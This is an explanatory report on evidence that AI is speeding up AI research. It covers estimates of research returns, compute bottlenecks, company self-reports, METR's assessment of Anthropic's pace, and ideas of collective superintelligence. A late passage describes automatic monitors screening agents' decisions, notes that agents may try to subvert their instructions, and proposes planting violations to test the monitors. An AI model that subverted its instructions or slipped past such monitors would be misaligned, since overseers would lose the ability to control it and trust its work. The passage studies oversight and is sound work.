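Research effort increased eighteenfold over 43 years, or just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times. This implies an *r* of about 5, although people often cite the increase in research effort as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

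The result depends heavily on which output is measured. The same study implies an *r* of only about a third for the productivity of the whole American economy, because doubling that productivity is much harder than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Chan and colleagues also point out that the study measures input by research spending, which covers equipment as well as people. The return to extra researchers alone would be lower.

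### Three fields of AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured output by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance fell. They say they measured input by counting the papers published in each field, but Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as a count of authors.

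The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1. All three intervals were calculated assuming that the underlying equation is right, so they don't account for the possibility that research stops following it once AI does the work.

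Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for output in each field. An average can show the ratio of λ to β but very little about either number separately. Ho and Whitfill call their estimates of λ, which are above 1, unrealistic. The speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so these data are much better evidence about whether fully automated research would accelerate than about how long a tenfold speed-up would take.

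Publication counts are a rough measure of research labour. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that work. Only growth enters the calculation, so the omission wouldn't matter if both fields had grown at the same rate. If computer vision grew more slowly, including it would reduce the measured growth in input and raise *r*.

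The output figures have problems too. They are based on the assumption that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The most serious problem is that AI companies bought far more compute while they were hiring more researchers, so counting publications credits the researchers with all the resulting progress. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers would increase while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed.

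Ho and Whitfill tried to deal with this by using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight and calculated that total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* just under 1.

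These estimates apply when researchers and compute grow together. If compute is fixed and extra researchers can only partly substitute for more compute, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate should be cut to a third. Their highest central figure would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6.

The size of the cut depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what follows from different values:

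- If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips well enough that progress still accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra researchers help but a fixed stock of chips reduces the return to them. This is the case behind the cut to a third.
- If σ is below 1, the stock of chips limits research however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case a fixed team of humans could already set off an explosion.

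To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers can substitute for each other. This version of the model gives an estimate of 2.58, so a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

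In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they had no good substitute for large experiments. The estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

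Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second equation also uses training compute as an explanatory variable for a quantity that is itself calculated partly from training compute, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence that the equation is correct.

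The ratio of a third may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. With a different calculation, Whitfill and Wu get 0.89 instead of 2.58. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical value of 1, unlike 2.58. Its error margin is about 0.1, so the data in that check fit the middle case, where σ is 1, quite well.

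The more recent model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not resolve the disagreement because it leaves shortages of compute for experiments to future research.

### Improvements that only pay off at large scale

Growing compute may also have inflated the measured output. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to identify the inventions responsible.

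Researchers trained small language models with individual modern components removed and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain for small models stayed under a hundredfold.

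Much of the missing progress seems to come from inventions whose benefits increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design that processes text one piece at a time. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of about 350.

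Another gain came from Chinchilla scaling, which means increasing training data at the same rate as model size. At 2023 budgets, this produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

These large figures are extrapolations from experiments in which the biggest transformer had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), tiny by commercial standards. The reconstructed total of 3,360-fold also falls short of 22,000-fold. But the finding that transformers gain more at larger scales doesn't depend on the exact totals.

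It implies that estimates of *r* are probably too high for a world with fixed compute. Suppose researchers invent a design that is 10 times as efficient at today's scale and 100 times as efficient at the scale companies will reach in five years. Over those five years, the measured gain grows from 10 times to 100 times without any new invention. Estimates of *r* include that growth as a return to research, but it would stop if companies stopped buying chips.

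The rate of progress even depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with the same modern design. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to plain transformers, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as a plain transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as about 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales. If research input triples each year, these rates give an *r* of about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which would have enough chips to benefit from discoveries that work only at large scale even if it got no new ones.

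Making those discoveries may also take a lot of compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Still, progress may depend less on growing compute than past experience suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected ever more compute. Academic laboratories, which have much less compute, already put some effort into making small training runs more productive. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might do the same, though nobody knows how much it could improve that way.

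### The threshold of 15% per point

Estimates of *r* alone concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present feedback loop, in which people still do much of the work, is already strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition has three factors:

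*r* × *u* × *v* > 1

Here *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and *v* is the number of index points that better software adds. The loop is strong enough if better software raises AI capability, and with it research effort, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements. In the simplest model with full automation, doubling software quality doubles research effort, so *u* × *v* equals 1 and the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

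Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They set *v* at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With these values, the condition holds if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

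They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still unclear. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about what sixteen successive increases of 9% would produce. Reaching the threshold would require a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

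The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. They also note that research needs compute as well as labour, so speeding up people's tasks raises total research effort by less than the speedup. If labour has one-third of the weight, even a real fourfold gain for staff adds only about 3% per point to research effort.

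The threshold is just as uncertain. Changing *r* while keeping *v* at 6.5 moves it considerably:

| Basis for *r* | *r* | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency and research input both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Lowest central estimate from publication counts | 1.2 | 13% |
| Highest central estimate from publication counts | 1.9 | 8% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year and input triples | 2.1 | 7% |

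The tenfold rate in the last row is a 2026 estimate that includes improvements made after initial training. With either of the last two values, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. The work on scale suggests a higher threshold, since an *r* of 0.8 would raise it to about 19%. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore reasonable but uncertain, and it depends more on doubts about the fourfold gain than on a precise threshold.

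Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were almost useless to researchers. An average over 16 points can hide such a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point.

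Spending on AI labour is another reason. In their model, *u* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of greater capability compared with more copies. Rough estimates put that value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would reach the threshold when about half its research spending went on running AI researchers, and at 0.15 nearly all of it would have to.

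OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the share must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be far below half.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief acceleration if AI can improve some of the processes that training depends on but not others, which then become bottlenecks.

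### Data that companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the information needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could measure and share, including the following:

| Data from companies | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024 | How fast software efficiency is improving |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research input is growing and how much of it AI supplies |
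| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | How fast human research labour is growing |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | How much measured progress depends on growing compute |
| Controlled trials of staff using more and less capable systems | How much research effort each point of capability adds |
| The share of technical advances that AI produces | How much AI contributes to research directly |

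The split of spending would be especially useful, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend running AI for research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this kind of information to the government and to independent auditors.

A company could test whether researchers can replace compute by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If most said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve very little, but doubling both would nearly double their progress, that would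 be evidence of a compute bottleneck.

Such answers would be opinions, and managers who have never had a million AI researchers may be poor judges of what they could do with that many. Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments, including tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

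## Measurements of AI doing AI research

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code, and outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Neither shows that progress has become self-sustaining. AI can take over most of a company's tasks without speeding up its research much, if the remaining tasks limit the pace. Research can also speed up once, because the staff have better tools, and then continue at the new pace. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

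### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Most of those in the table come from its *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in June 2026. The last row comes from an index the company introduced in September.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Tracking software |
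| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| Claude's next research step better than the human's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Timing and correctness checks |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models |

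Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its main codebase. People probably wrote well under 20% of Anthropic's merged code, because the lines that its software doesn't credit to Claude include some that Claude wrote and some that other programs generated.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more than they used to, so the software is probably missing much of Claude's code. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

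The training-program task has the most objective score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times faster. But every model starts from the same code, so the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work.

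Judgement is harder to score. For the "next step" measure, Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether that suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Because Anthropic picked choices that had gone badly, almost any sensible alternative had a fair chance of winning. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in the models' win rate on the first set is more informative than either percentage alone, though with 129 cases each has a margin of error of almost nine points.

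Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the supervised strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size.

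The index covers a wider range of work. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

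Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model reading the records could easily miss advice that someone gave in person.

Even an accurate figure of 26% wouldn't show how much Claude had sped up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, and people still have to supervise the work it leads.

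OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI wants an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress.

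### Tests from outside the companies

The best-known outside measure is the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only a few minutes. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

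METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and found faster recent growth. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight each year, compared with about 3.3 when it doubles every seven months.

This acceleration may have causes other than AI doing research. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute. On that view, part of the recent fast growth comes from developers moving compute into a productive method they had barely used, and they can't keep raising its share indefinitely.

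METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it has too few long tasks to estimate the horizon more precisely. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks around that length and longer. With so few, a handful of lucky or unlucky attempts could change the estimate a great deal. Adding tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person.

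Tests of reproducing research have also become too easy. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must obtain the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but it is much easier than producing valuable new results.

The company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist-v2 to carry out the whole research process. The system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers without templates from its developers, and one of its papers passed peer review in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Sakana had submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, and it withdrew the accepted one before publication. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do. An account of the research pipeline later appeared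 in *Nature*. The experiment showed that a machine could produce an acceptable minor paper, which few people would have expected five years earlier, but such a paper may do nothing to improve the next AI system.

Results from the companies' own tests are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. His argument covers only one company's tasks, but it fits the broader pattern that AI does best when a quick, reliable score shows whether a change has helped.

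### Whether help from AI produces more

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

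The original trial used AI tools from early 2025, so its result is now a poor guide to how useful such tools are. In a follow-up with newer tools, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The original trial is still good evidence that people can believe they are working faster with AI when they are actually slower.

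More code doesn't guarantee more finished software, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck and that its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue.

In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed a similar, earlier staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

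By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimates come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. Some of the extra output may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to make them, so the company gained much less than four years of labour.

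Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the eightfold increase in code. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding has one-third of the weight in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2.

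Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If Claude used twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and output in this example would rise only 1.6-fold. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that even a very large increase in code can produce only a fairly modest increase in research.

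### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

A direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

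METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

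That interval doesn't account for every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier performance or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Slow progress in that period would make the later acceleration look larger.

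METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping people, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it has added 0.72 to the original pace, and other changes have added 0.18. The speed-up from AI alone is then about 1.6 times if today's pace is compared with what it would be without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18), or about 1.7 times if AI's contribution is added to the original pace (1 + 0.72). METR's estimate is therefore largely consistent with the system card (the technical report on a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. According to thezvi in *AI R&D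 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card.

Anthropic's public statements still left out how close its estimate was to a doubling. In its August report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader would reasonably imagine a much lower figure.

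The same numbers matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could support several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

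His reason is plausible, but the missing data affect the result. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic trained between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 without the newest of these models. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once when Mythos arrived and otherwise continued at the same rate.

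Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could have gained from a report of rapid progress. But its own public figure was lower than METR's, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely. Some well-informed observers had also expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it covers one company and depends heavily on trust in the evaluators.

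### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

An AI company can make two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at its old pace, through two different processes. Better tools can suddenly raise its pace from 1 to 2 and keep it there, or its pace can climb steadily from 1 to 3. In the following year, the company makes two years' worth of progress again in the first case, but four in the second if its pace keeps climbing to 5. Scores from a few models over one year can't reliably distinguish the two cases, particularly when the estimate of the average pace runs from 1.3 to 3.

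Even a steady rise might not be self-sustaining, because companies keep adding outside inputs such as compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not show that progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing.

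Researchers have observed AI automating many research tasks, and there is reasonable though uncertain evidence that research at Anthropic has become faster. Nobody has observed self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, with its threshold of 15% per index point, suggests that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree but think newer systems are probably getting close.

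METR found no major shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because the data cover about a year and don't show whether AI can learn to choose good research problems.

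The clearest evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be AI progress that kept speeding up while a company's staff and compute stayed fixed. No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but a shortage of chips or money might create similar conditions. If compute growth slowed sharply and models still improved faster every few months, the case would be much stronger. If progress slowed along with compute, AI assistance would look more like a useful tool that still depends on growing investment.

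Measurements of AI research should cover oversight as well as speed. Companies could track how researchers divide their time between doing work and checking it, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. During one week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

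In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures show how much supervision already depends on AI, but not how many problems the monitors missed. A company could estimate that by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many the monitors catch.

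## The case for collective superintelligence from human societies and evolution

People who expect superintelligence to be collective draw most of their evidence from human societies and other living things.

### From the World Brain to "collective superintelligence"

In *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells proposed a permanent encyclopaedia that experts around the world would keep up to date and that anyone could consult on microfilm. He hoped that shared knowledge would help prevent another war. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a "noosphere", a layer of thought spreading around the planet, and expected human minds to converge on a final unity with God.

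In a 1962 report, Engelbart proposed using computers to help people handle complicated problems. He later spoke of raising a group's "collective IQ".

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, began comparing the web to a brain in the 1990s. Links between pages resemble connections between neurons, and a website could strengthen the links that people follow most often. In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, he argued that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a "global brain" of people, computers and other technology, because intelligence depends on constant interaction with the outside world. But an AI with its own robots and laboratory instruments would also interact with the world, so this argument doesn't show that people are necessary.

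Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, uses a much looser standard in *Superminds* (2018). He defines a "supermind" as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, which includes companies, markets and democracies. Superminds already exist, but they don't meet Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence.

Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, applies Bostrom's phrase "collective superintelligence" to networked people. His software divides a large group into small conversations and uses AI agents to carry ideas between them. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), he and his colleagues report that groups of about 35 people answered 80.5% of the questions on an intelligence test correctly, compared with 45.6% for people working alone. This put the groups in the 97th percentile. However, a group of 35 ordinary people has about a two-in-three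 chance of including somebody who could match that score alone. The software helped groups find good answers, but the result is far from superintelligence.

### Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas on the next leap

In March 2026 Evans and colleagues, from a Google research team, published a more ambitious argument in *Science*. They claim that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and language then let people build on existing knowledge without having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored this shared intelligence in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

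Evans and colleagues regard language models as social intelligence in a new form, because the models learn from an enormous record of people explaining things, arguing and correcting one another. They also cite their own experiments, in which reasoning models seemed to debate with themselves. They conclude that the next leap in intelligence will come from a society of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

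The historical evidence for this argument is uneven. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Writing and bureaucracy are stronger evidence, because they clearly let societies do things that no individual could.

Even a perfect historical record wouldn't show that superintelligence will be collective, because the Sumerians had no alternative. They couldn't enlarge anyone's brain, so they could get more thinking done only by connecting the brains they had. AI developers can connect many models, but they can also train a bigger one or let a single model think for longer, and both methods have worked well. Training on human writing doesn't show it either, because a model can learn from society and still think alone, like a hermit who has read a whole library.

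Evans and colleagues argue that belief in a single godlike machine also leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist", when governments should be designing rules for mixed societies of people and AI agents. They cite Vinge and Kurzweil for the view they reject, but Vinge's routes to superintelligence included a network of computers and their users, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. Their criticism better fits Yudkowsky's picture of one project whose AI improves itself and leaves everyone else behind.

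Many current policy proposals don't assume a single mind, though. A rule that requires developers to test a model before release applies whether the model later runs as one agent or a million. The criticism is stronger against a regulator who tests one agent alone and assumes that a thousand will behave the same way together.

### A general factor in small groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris, Malone and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups.

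In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and did a typing task. They then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18%. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%.

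These percentages are less impressive than they sound. The largest factor would account for at least 20% of the variation even with five unrelated tasks, and with an average correlation of 0.28 it must account for at least 42%.

More surprisingly, the members' own intelligence seemed to matter little. A group's success at checkers had a correlation of 0.52 with its score on the general factor, but only 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

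Assigning people to groups at random may have made individual intelligence look less important than it is. In random groups of three, high and low scorers partly cancel out, so the groups' average scores vary only about 58% as much as individual scores. This leaves less variation in average intelligence to explain differences in group performance.

By late 2019 every replication by Woolley and her associates had found the factor, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by members of her team, reported the factor in online groups as well as in groups that met in person. But according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the dispute, independent researchers found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by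 text.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors explained the scores better than one, though this is a small sample for choosing between statistical models. They also describe another team's experiments, in which individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If that is right, a separate group intelligence would add little to the explanation.

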